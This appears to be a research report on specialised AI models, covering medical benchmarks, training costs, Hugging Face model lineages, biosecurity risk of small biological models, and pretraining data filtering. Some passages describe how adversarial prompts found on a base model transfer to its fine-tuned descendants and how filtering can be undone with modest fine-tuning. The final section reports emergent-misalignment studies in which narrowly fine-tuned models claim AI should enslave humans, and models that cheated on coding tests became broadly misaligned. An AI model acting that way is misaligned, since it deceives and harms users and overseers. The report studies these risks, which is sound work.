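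The overall scores are close, with two medical models slightly ahead of Claude 4.6 Sonnet. GPT-5.5 scored well above all three in diagnosis. But Baichuan-M2 diagnosed about as well as a general model fifty times its size, which is an advantage if a hospital has to run the model on its own machines.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) found the same pattern with a wider gap. GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, well above the best medical model. MedGemma scored 5.9%, roughly the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results also depend on the type of task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all general models at assigning specific psychiatric diagnoses, but scored 81.7% on management plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%.

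None of these tests isolates the effect of medical training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found most medical models no better than general ones, but warns that the models differ in generation and scale as well as in specialisation. Jeong and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing each medical model with its base model, but the models they tested are now old.

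Two studies of OpenEvidence, a clinical assistant that many American doctors use, reached opposite conclusions. One of them, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), compared OpenEvidence and a rival tool with GPT, Gemini and Claude. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

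In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. For accuracy, the specialised tool OpenEvidence had a share of wins minus share of losses of +25 percentage points, compared with about −2 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21 for GPT-5.5. All the general models could search the web.

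Much of the disagreement may come from the source of the questions. Vishwanath and colleagues took theirs from a health organisation's ChatGPT service, and Feng and colleagues from OpenEvidence, so each study's results favoured the product whose users had written the questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also did better on a public question set, though its lead in accuracy was only 14 points.

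Both studies have other weaknesses. A reviewer of the first version of the *Nature Medicine* paper wrote that it contained "fundamental flaws", according to the published *Peer Review File*. The part of that paper that used real questions relied on 12 graders at one institution. OpenEvidence ran the other study's survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished it. The physician study is still decent evidence that a product built for doctors can please them more than a general chatbot does. It can't show how much of that comes from a specially trained model and how much from better searching and presentation.

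### Price, speed and very small models

A specialised model can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a general one. Rosenblat (2026) argues in *When Smaller Models Win* that a small model is often the better tool for a narrow job, and uses chess as the first example. ChatGPT and some of its competitors became notorious for making illegal moves, while Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, is stronger than any human player. The example supports purpose-built software more than small language models, because Stockfish works by searching through possible moves.

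Rosenblat also trained a language model with 15 million parameters on chess games, using a Mac mini. It predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. The experiment shows how little hardware a specialised model can need, but he didn't test it against a general model, so it's unclear which would predict moves better. His other examples include a four-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search tests, though that baseline dates from 2025.

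His case for adapters, the small LoRA add-ons described earlier, is about cost. A hosting company can load a customer's adapter onto a base model it already runs for other people, so the customer doesn't need to rent a whole machine. The customer can also take the adapter to another host. Adapters are less likely than full fine-tuning to make a model lose other skills, but the risk remains. Thomson Reuters tried simple LoRA fine-tuning first and found that the model improved on the target tasks but got worse at others.

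Database queries are a good test of the price argument because a computer can check a query by running it. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people score 93% on a standard test of translating questions into queries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s, at a cost the team considers prohibitive for heavy use. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* page announces a specialised model with human-level accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

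That claim again comes from the model's makers, working with Thinking Machines. If it holds, it is an exception to the rule about private data, because public examples of this kind of code are plentiful. The specialised model's answers could be checked automatically, which lets a developer use extra compute for more practice without collecting more text. But lower running costs repay the cost of training only at high volume, as in the earlier break-even calculation for small pretrained models.

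### Images and proteins

General models learn mostly from text, so specialised models ought to have a larger advantage with other kinds of data. Results on medical images give some support for this. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. Its smallest version used a 500th as much computation as the most computationally demanding rival. MedGemma also lost little of Gemma 3's general ability. The two earlier medical image models that Jeong and colleagues tested showed little or no improvement over their base models.

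Proteins are further from ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids of twenty common kinds, and web pages contain little information about which chains fold into which shapes. Researchers therefore train protein models from scratch on databases of sequences and structures. To design a protein that binds to a chosen target, they often use several models in turn. One generates a shape, another finds a sequence that should fold into it, and a third predicts whether the result will bind.

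A general model could be useful without replacing these specialised models. It could write the code that runs them, pass results from one to the next and choose which designs to test. A laboratory might then need its specialised models mainly as tools for a general model. Similarly, Thomson's rivals did well once they could search Westlaw.

A failed design also matters less when a laboratory can test many. If each design had an independent one-in-ten chance of binding its target, a laboratory that tested 20 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A model that designs proteins less well than a specialised one could therefore still be good enough if tests are cheap.

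### How long a lead lasts

Sceptics of customisation reply that the next general model will erase any lead a specialised model has. BloombergGPT's history and some recent results support them. *KlinikeBench* (2026) counts a clinical case as passed only if the model makes the right diagnosis, takes all the necessary actions and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.8% of cases and its successor, Opus 5, passed 29.4%. A medical model that scored ten points higher than Opus 4.8 would therefore score below Opus 5.

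Progress isn't that regular, though. Opus 5.5 scored 28.8% on the same test, no better than Opus 5. Among older models, *LiveClin* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on clinical cases. On Bridgewater's tasks, GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. Those figures predate GPT-6, so it is unclear whether Bridgewater still leads.

Chen and colleagues judge that their base model was about level with the frontier of November 2025, and that their training took it past several models released as late as June 2026 on many tasks. By this rough measure, customisation gained them up to seven months, and a company that trained once and stopped would lose the benefit in well under a year.

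A company can retrain its specialised model when a better open model is released. C3 AI has repeated its process on five generations of open models. The documents, labels and tests can be reused each time, and they are the expensive part. Thomson's final training run took only about 1% of the project's budget. A fair comparison is therefore between a new general model and a specialised model rebuilt on the newest open model. As long as open models stay close to the frontier, a company with good private data can keep its specialised model competitive.

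Specialised models are most likely to keep their lead where the right answer depends on something private, such as an investor's taste or a hospital's rules for sorting requests. Even there, the lead may shrink. On Bridgewater's tasks, written instructions alone took general models most of the way from 50% to the specialised model's 84.7%, and a future general model that makes better use of instructions and examples could close more of the gap without any training on the tasks. Bridgewater would then have to justify its model by its running cost.

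## How many specialised models exist and how well they can be tracked

Nobody has counted the world's specialised models. The nearest thing to a full count is the catalogue of Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reported just over 300,000 models there in August 2023. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026, about ten times as many. The catalogue also includes image generators, speech recognisers and robot controllers, and many entries are copies of others.

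### Families of models

The most detailed study of the catalogue, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), analysed 1.86 million models. Developers can record which model they started from, and the study used these records to draw family trees. A child model may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, an adapter, a merger of several models, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory.

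Laufer and colleagues don't give an overall share of derived models, but their counts give a minimum. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links, so at least one model in ten was a fine-tuned version of another. Their licence comparison covers 320,065 parent-child pairs, which would put the share of derived models nearer 17%, though a merged model has several parents and may be counted more than once. The true share is probably much higher, because recording a parent is voluntary and a third of the models had no model card, the page that describes a model and usually names its parent.

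Developers often build new models from ones that were already fine-tuned. This happened in 40,922 cases, about a fifth of the total. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

A few parents account for much of the family tree. The study's counts include about 120 million pairs of siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent. The 191,072 children therefore have about 1,250 siblings each on average, which is possible only if some parents have thousands of children.

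Newer figures also show this concentration. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 82,506 of Google's models and about 58,000 of Meta's. Together these made up about a tenth of all public models at the time. Qwen alone was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, roughly 8% of all new models.

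These totals depend heavily on the definition of a derivative:

| Source of the count | What it includes | Qwen derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Derivative models | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | Every model tagged "Qwen" | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Derivatives on its own site | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Not stated | over 300,000 |

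Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure, which came from a company statement and is about twice Hugging Face's count for the same month.

Many derivatives involve no new training. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM model with 18 direct children, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned. The count of 151,448 derivatives is therefore higher than the number of specialised models, perhaps by a lot.

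### Documentation from parent to child

In the 2025 study, a child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, a drop of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these words only on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, so they suspect the training software writes them.

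A child model's card can be shorter without being worse, because its developer can rely on the parent's card for whatever hasn't changed. But the parent's card can't describe the new training data, which is what an outsider most needs to know about a specialised model.

In 15% of the parent-child pairs, the child also had a different licence from its parent, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on to everyone who receives a derivative. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither contains such restrictions, so someone who downloads the child may never learn that they existed.

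### What the counts miss and what they inflate

Public counts miss the models that matter most for judging who can exploit private data. Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters have good reasons to keep the models described earlier private, and a hospital that trains a model on patient notes has even less reason to publish it. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that half of the Fortune 500 companies run their own private or open models on Hugging Face. This suggests that public counts miss many models, but the figure doesn't show how many models there are and excludes those that companies run on their own machines.

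Abandoned experiments, by contrast, inflate the counts. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Software agents also created about one in seven new repositories (models, datasets and small applications) in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

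Download counts are an imperfect measure of usefulness, though. Hugging Face (2026) warns that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, because testing software downloads the same model repeatedly. A useful model can also have very few downloads, since one that sorts a single clinic's letters needs to be downloaded only once.

Specialised models in particular appear to be multiplying. 凤凰网 reports that developers released about 14,800 scientific models on Hugging Face between January and 20 November 2026, compared with 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model in East Africa that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Narrow models can also be very popular. The most downloaded model in the 2025 study detects explicit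 images.

### Does the trade-off lead to proliferation?

The argument that trading compute for data will spread specialised models has four steps: extra compute can get more out of scarce data, the compute is affordable, the resulting model beats a general one or costs less to run, and many people will therefore build one.

The experiments support the claim that extra compute can stretch training data, but against a well-tuned baseline the gain was equivalent to having only about two to four times as much text. Stretching data explains little of the growth in the number of models on Hugging Face, because most builders briefly fine-tune a base model. The trade-off matters more to people working on subjects so far from public text that a base model has learned little about them.

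Affordability is easiest to judge with an example. To get about as much as a single 1.4-billion-parameter model can learn from 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues' recipe takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 1,100 times the usual run. Suppose the developer has one modern accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training sustains 40% of that:

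1.3 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,500 seconds, or about nine hours.

At the Slowrun contest's quoted price of about $1.90 per GPU-hour, the run costs less than $20. Finding the right settings takes many more runs, but fifty would still cost under $1,000.

Larger datasets cost more. The equivalent model for five billion tokens takes about 5,800 accelerator-hours, or $11,000. Real bills will be higher than these estimates. By the same arithmetic, Thomson Reuters' pass over 200 billion tokens should have cost about $27,000, but the company put the cost of its final training run, which also taught the model to use search tools, at just under $450,000. A medium-sized firm could still afford these sums.

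One objection is that replacing data with compute must favour whoever has the most compute. If a small firm can use a thousand times the usual amount, a frontier laboratory can use far more.

But the laboratory can't apply the same multiple to its own largest runs. Multiplying the compute of Grok 4 by 1,100 gives 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take a million of these accelerators 44 years. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run of that size is more than four years away. The small firm can use the method in full today because its dataset is small.

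If the laboratory could get the small dataset, it would gain little by spending its compute on that instead. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the nine-hour model made the text as useful as 2.1 times as much text, and they estimated that unlimited compute would raise this to 5.17 times. So a laboratory with a million chips could extract at most about two and a half times as much from the same text as a firm with one chip. Better methods may raise both figures, but the return on compute still levels off.

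The objection is much stronger for base models. Only a few companies can afford to train good ones, and nearly everyone else depends on their decision to publish. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, on Hugging Face's summer report, notes that even among American open models with over 100 billion parameters, most of those released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. If the large developers stopped publishing, people could keep using existing models, but these would soon fall behind the frontier. Specialised models can therefore spread widely while a few companies control the base models they are built from.

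The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a specialised model beats a general one. This is true on some narrow tasks with private data, but in medicine general models usually perform better. A specialised model also inherits any weakness in its base model. On a test of scientific research tasks cited by 凤凰网, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, so a laboratory that adapts an open model for research starts with a much weaker model.

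The claim about running costs has better support. On a software engineering test in the same report, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Neither model was specialised, but someone who fine-tunes an open model like GLM-5.3 starts with much of the cost advantage.

People who can build a specialised model won't necessarily do so. Skilled labour seems to limit the number of good specialised models more than compute does. Bridgewater depended on expert labels and a skilled team, and the final training run was a tiny part of Thomson Reuters' costs. Software agents may reduce this need for skilled labour, since they can already write the code, run the trials and publish the result. The most likely outcome is that there will be a very large number of specialised models, but only a much smaller number will be better than the models their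 owners could rent.

### What monitors can see

A cloud company knows who rents its machines, how many chips they use and for how long. That is enough to detect a frontier training run, which takes hundreds of millions of accelerator-hours, but a nine-hour training job on one chip looks like ordinary business use. To recognise it as training, the company would have to inspect the program or the data, and a hospital with confidential records could hardly allow that. Whoever trains the model can also avoid the cloud by buying a single machine.

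Companies that sell fine-tuning can see more, because the customer hands over the training data and chooses a base model from a list. They could check the data for dangerous material and test the finished model before releasing it. But Hugging Face notes that Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, offers only models with published weights. A customer who wants to avoid checks can download the same base model and train it elsewhere. Checks work better when the service is the only way to fine-tune a model, as with models whose developers keep the weights secret.

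Specialised models are easiest to find on model hubs. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) calls Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many developers distribute their work through it. The site could require every uploader to name the parent model. It can also remove a model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

Downloads are also concentrated enough that reviewers could cover most public use without checking all three million entries. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, account for nearly all downloads, and 25 people could review them in a year if they spent an hour on each. They would still miss private models and any obscure upload that only one dangerous person wants.

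### Inferring a model's parent

When a model's documentation is missing or false, investigators can try to identify its parent from the model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they still resemble the parent's.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that unrelated models of the same design develop some of the same structure during training, so the comparison takes more than subtracting one set of numbers from another. Its method removes this shared structure and compares what is left. In tests on small networks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when the derived model had been compressed or had lost some of its parameters. The method also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 design into three relatives and seven unrelated models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

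Distilled models counted as unrelated to their teachers in these tests. That is correct about the weights, but a distilled model may still have picked up much of its teacher's ability. An investigator who compared only weights would miss that connection.

Most such tests also can't show which model came first, because swapping the two models doesn't change the score. *Witness Overlap* (2026) offers a method for finding the direction of descent and for distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. If two hospital models share a fault, this can help the hospitals identify the parent model and contact its supplier.

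Investigators often have no access to the weights and can only send the model questions. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for this case that reduces the answers to a limited set of choices, then checks whether two models' choices are similar. Tests based on answers tend to be less exact. When *TokenPrint* (2026) compared 32 models with known histories, its method placed distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 close to the right relatives but had trouble identifying the exact parent.

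A developer who recorded the order of its training text can test whether another model derives from its own. Text leaves a stronger trace in a model the later it appears in training. Developers normally shuffle the text at random, so an unrelated model should not show stronger traces of passages from the end of that particular run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) bases its test on this difference, and also considers whether a developer could prove that a social media bot runs on its model using only the account's posts.

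*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild the whole family tree. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it was trained on, and models later fine-tuned from it should keep some of that increase. The method infers which models were fine-tuned from which by checking which increases they share. It needs the models' probabilities as well as their answers. One proposed use is to audit a model after an outside contractor has fine-tuned it.

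All of these methods start with a suspect model. They could help a regulator trace a faulty model back to its source, but they can't find a model that a company keeps on its server and hasn't announced.

### Testing families, and the flaws they share

No evaluator can test three million models thoroughly. If fine-tuned models resemble the models they were made from, an evaluator could test the most popular base models in depth and then check only what changed in each fine-tuned model.

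There is some evidence that fine-tuned models inherit flaws from their base models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are texts designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed on a base model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

This makes keeping a fine-tuned model private a weaker defence. An attacker can download the public base model, spend as long as necessary finding prompts that break it, and then try them on the private one. The attacker needs to know or guess the base, but so many derivatives are built on Qwen that guessing isn't hard.

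Models built from the same base are also more likely to fail in the same cases. If a hospital and its software supplier both use descendants of one model, the supplier's model may be a poor check on the hospital's. When the base model's developer fixes a flaw, existing descendants don't receive the fix, because each is a separate copy. Each owner has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, and an owner whose model card doesn't name the base model may not know there is anything to fix.

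Family testing can't replace tests of individual models, because fine-tuning can add a flaw the parent never had. Testing random samples of derivatives would help estimate how common such flaws are. If an evaluator tests 300 randomly chosen Qwen derivatives and finds none with a particular flaw, they can conclude with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all Qwen derivatives have it. But up to about 1,500 of the 151,448 derivatives could still have the flaw, and the evaluator wouldn't know which ones.

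## Risks from specialised models that need little compute

Training compute is a reasonable guide to how many things a language model can do, but a much poorer guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing, because that depends heavily on the training data. Biology is the best field in which to check this, because researchers there train fairly small models on DNA and protein sequences, including some from viruses.

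### The compute behind biological models

Biological sequence models learn much as language models do, but from strings of DNA bases or amino acids instead of text. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey commissioned by the funder Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset and range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

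Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on nine trillion DNA bases (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). If each base counts as one token, the formula 6ND gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest biological models with an estimate | 10¹⁷ | 1/5,000,000,000 |
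| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | about 1/230 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1/13 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Training compute is also growing for biological models, but not clearly faster than for frontier language models. Epoch AI estimates recent growth at 3.7-fold a year for the leading protein language models and 2.2-fold for more specialised protein models, such as those that predict structure. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. The uncertainty interval for the protein language models runs from 2.0-fold to 6.0-fold, so it's unclear whether the gap between them and frontier language models is widening.

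Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data hold biological models back more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based partly on expert interviews, Teran (2026) also calls data a critical bottleneck. She gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that attributes large performance gains to proprietary data and methods. An outsider who knew only how much compute the company used could not have explained those gains.

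### What the models can and cannot do

Biological models are already good at some design tasks. Teran cites work in which designed proteins bound their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do. The models are much less reliable on cases unlike their training data, and they are particularly weak at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Larger models aren't always better. In a 2025 comparison, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity. A design also still has to work in a laboratory, which Teran considers a significant constraint.

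The most systematic assessment of misuse is the Global Risk Index, from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers picked 57 advanced AI biological tools to study in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Some of the red tools predict changes that could help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

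The other 29 tools, about half, needed no immediate action, even though the researchers had looked for the most advanced ones. So working with biological data doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. The index rates potential for misuse, which doesn't show that anybody could cause harm with a given tool.

The 57 tools came from a much longer list, which the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts at 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Zakaria (2026), in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives 1,131. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of them with modest compute and open datasets, so controls designed around large computing clusters may not cover them.

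Developers don't seem to be more careful with tools that could do more harm. According to the review, eight of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. The index also showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how easy it is to get, although a weak correlation could have been missed with only 57 tools.

A small biological model can become more useful to a non-expert when a general model operates it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models could manage the initial steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. They recommend testing whether agents can also design things with the tools. The compute used to train the biological model does not indicate the risk from this combination, because the general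 model supplies the planning and explanations. General models can now also design some proteins themselves.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers a RAND report from August that describes AI-enabled bioweapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk. One of the report's authors said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

### How many have safeguards

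Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its survey, or about 38. More than half of those were frontier language models, which the survey includes because people use them for biology. Only 1.4% of the other models had documented safeguards. Based on the published percentages, that is about 17 models, of which 11 had safety training after pretraining and six had filtered training data.

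An earlier count, quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools. The share has hardly changed since then, and the newer figure would be lower without the language models it includes.

The 1.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these models do things like predicting whether a small molecule will bind to a protein, and it isn't obvious what a safeguard would be for. Neither survey gives the more important figure, which is the share of dangerous models that have safeguards. Epoch AI also didn't test whether the safeguards work. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, so for most there is no sign that the developers considered whether a safeguard was necessary.

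### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is the best-known case of a developer removing hazardous biological data before training. The team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. (Some accounts, such as BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, mention only viruses that infect humans, which is a narrower set.)

Excluding these viruses from the training data had the intended effect. Although Evo 2 was trained on trillions of bases from other organisms, ScienceBlog reports that it did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and that the results were "effectively random" when testers tried to make it produce the viruses' proteins.

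Evo 2's developers published its weights, so anyone can train it further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering viral proteins out of the training data works moderately well, and better in larger models. However, someone with the removed data and modest computing resources can undo the effect.

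An evaluator therefore has to consider what data somebody might add to a model as well as what the model can do now. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings make this argument about Evo 2 in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), and point out that outsiders can't easily judge what a private or state-controlled dataset would contribute. They add that large collections of harmless genomes may also be a concern, because a model can learn general biology from them.

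### Keeping hazardous text out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more thoroughly with text in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical except that some were trained without documents about potentially hazardous biology.

The filter worked in two stages. Software flagged documents with at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. In the final phase of training, the software flagged 9.36% of the documents, and the classifier kept almost half of them. The classifier added less than 1% to the training compute. For one version of the filtered model, every flagged document was removed without using the classifier.

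To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions about dual-use biology, meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing any. Always picking the longest answer was enough to score 46% on the original four-choice exam, so the team removed the questions that models could guess without reading them. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

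The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best existing methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models. This is encouraging for anyone who publishes a base model, since thousands of people may fine-tune it for harmless reasons.

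O'Brien and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- They tested one size of model, on text only, and without the training that turns a model into an assistant.
- Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a dangerous project would require.
- Stronger attacks than theirs may exist.
- A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Another safeguard helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood further training and supplied documents together.

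O'Brien and colleagues also say that 305 million tokens "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. By the 6ND formula, it takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 1,800th of the pretraining compute, so the protection can't come from the price of compute. They think it comes from the difficulty of getting good text. The makers of the exam reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which were deliberately fairly harmless.

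Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with scale. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method hid individual medical words and phrases. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a 30th of the compute.

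The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. If the models were trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so Rathi and Radford had no unfiltered model weak enough for a direct comparison. The exam results don't depend on this figure. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine.

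### If models learn more from less text

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data protects a model only while that text is hard to get in sufficient quantity. Better methods for learning from scarce text weaken this protection because they reduce the quantity needed. The regularisation and ensemble methods described earlier made a small dataset as useful as one roughly two to four times its size would be with a well-tuned baseline. If the gain carried over to fine-tuning a filtered model, someone would need roughly a quarter to a half as much hazardous text. That would be a real loss of protection, but much smaller than the more-than-tenfold advantage over other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues measured for filtering.

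Compute can't supply hazardous facts that are missing from the training data, just as it can't supply a manufacturer's unpublished test results. Methods that use extra compute to make up for limited data therefore mainly help people who already have a collection of hazardous data. This is one reason for proposals to control access to the most hazardous datasets.

The small amounts of text that filters miss are a more awkward problem. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. No filter catches everything, and a model that learns more from each example will learn more from whatever the filter missed. In the threshold experiments with invented biographies, larger models could learn rarer facts, so a filter that is good enough for a small model might fail for a large one.

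Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, with filtering becoming more effective as models grew. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford measured average performance on medical text, while the biography experiments tested single facts. A large model could be poor at medicine overall and still know a few rare facts that the filter missed. For hazardous knowledge, those facts may matter most, so I'd put more weight on tests of specific facts than on average loss.

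A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question. Evo 2's failure on the excluded viruses suggests that such inference isn't easy for current biological models, but Evo 2 is only one model, and better reasoning would presumably make it easier.

### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

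Filtering training data is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training did not reliably make models harder to corrupt. They suspect this is because bad behaviour doesn't require precise facts. A few thousand examples can be enough to produce it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model did so 6% of the time.

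Later experiments found the effect in other models and with other kinds of data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These are the approximate rates on the eight selected questions:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | almost none |
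| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Insecure code | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | up to 50% |
| Qwen2.5 models | Bad advice | up to 40% |

Turner and colleagues also saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. The training needs little compute. If each of 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than half an hour on the single accelerator assumed earlier.

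The same insecure code produced no misalignment when the user in each example asked for it to teach a security class, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it. Repetition was also a poor replacement for data in this case. With the same number of training steps, 500 examples repeated many times had much less effect than 6,000 different ones.

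Researchers at OpenAI found a plausible mechanism for emergent misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened an internal feature that is otherwise most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening that feature directly made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to repair it. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tests also became misaligned more broadly, and that telling them during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the broader misalignment.

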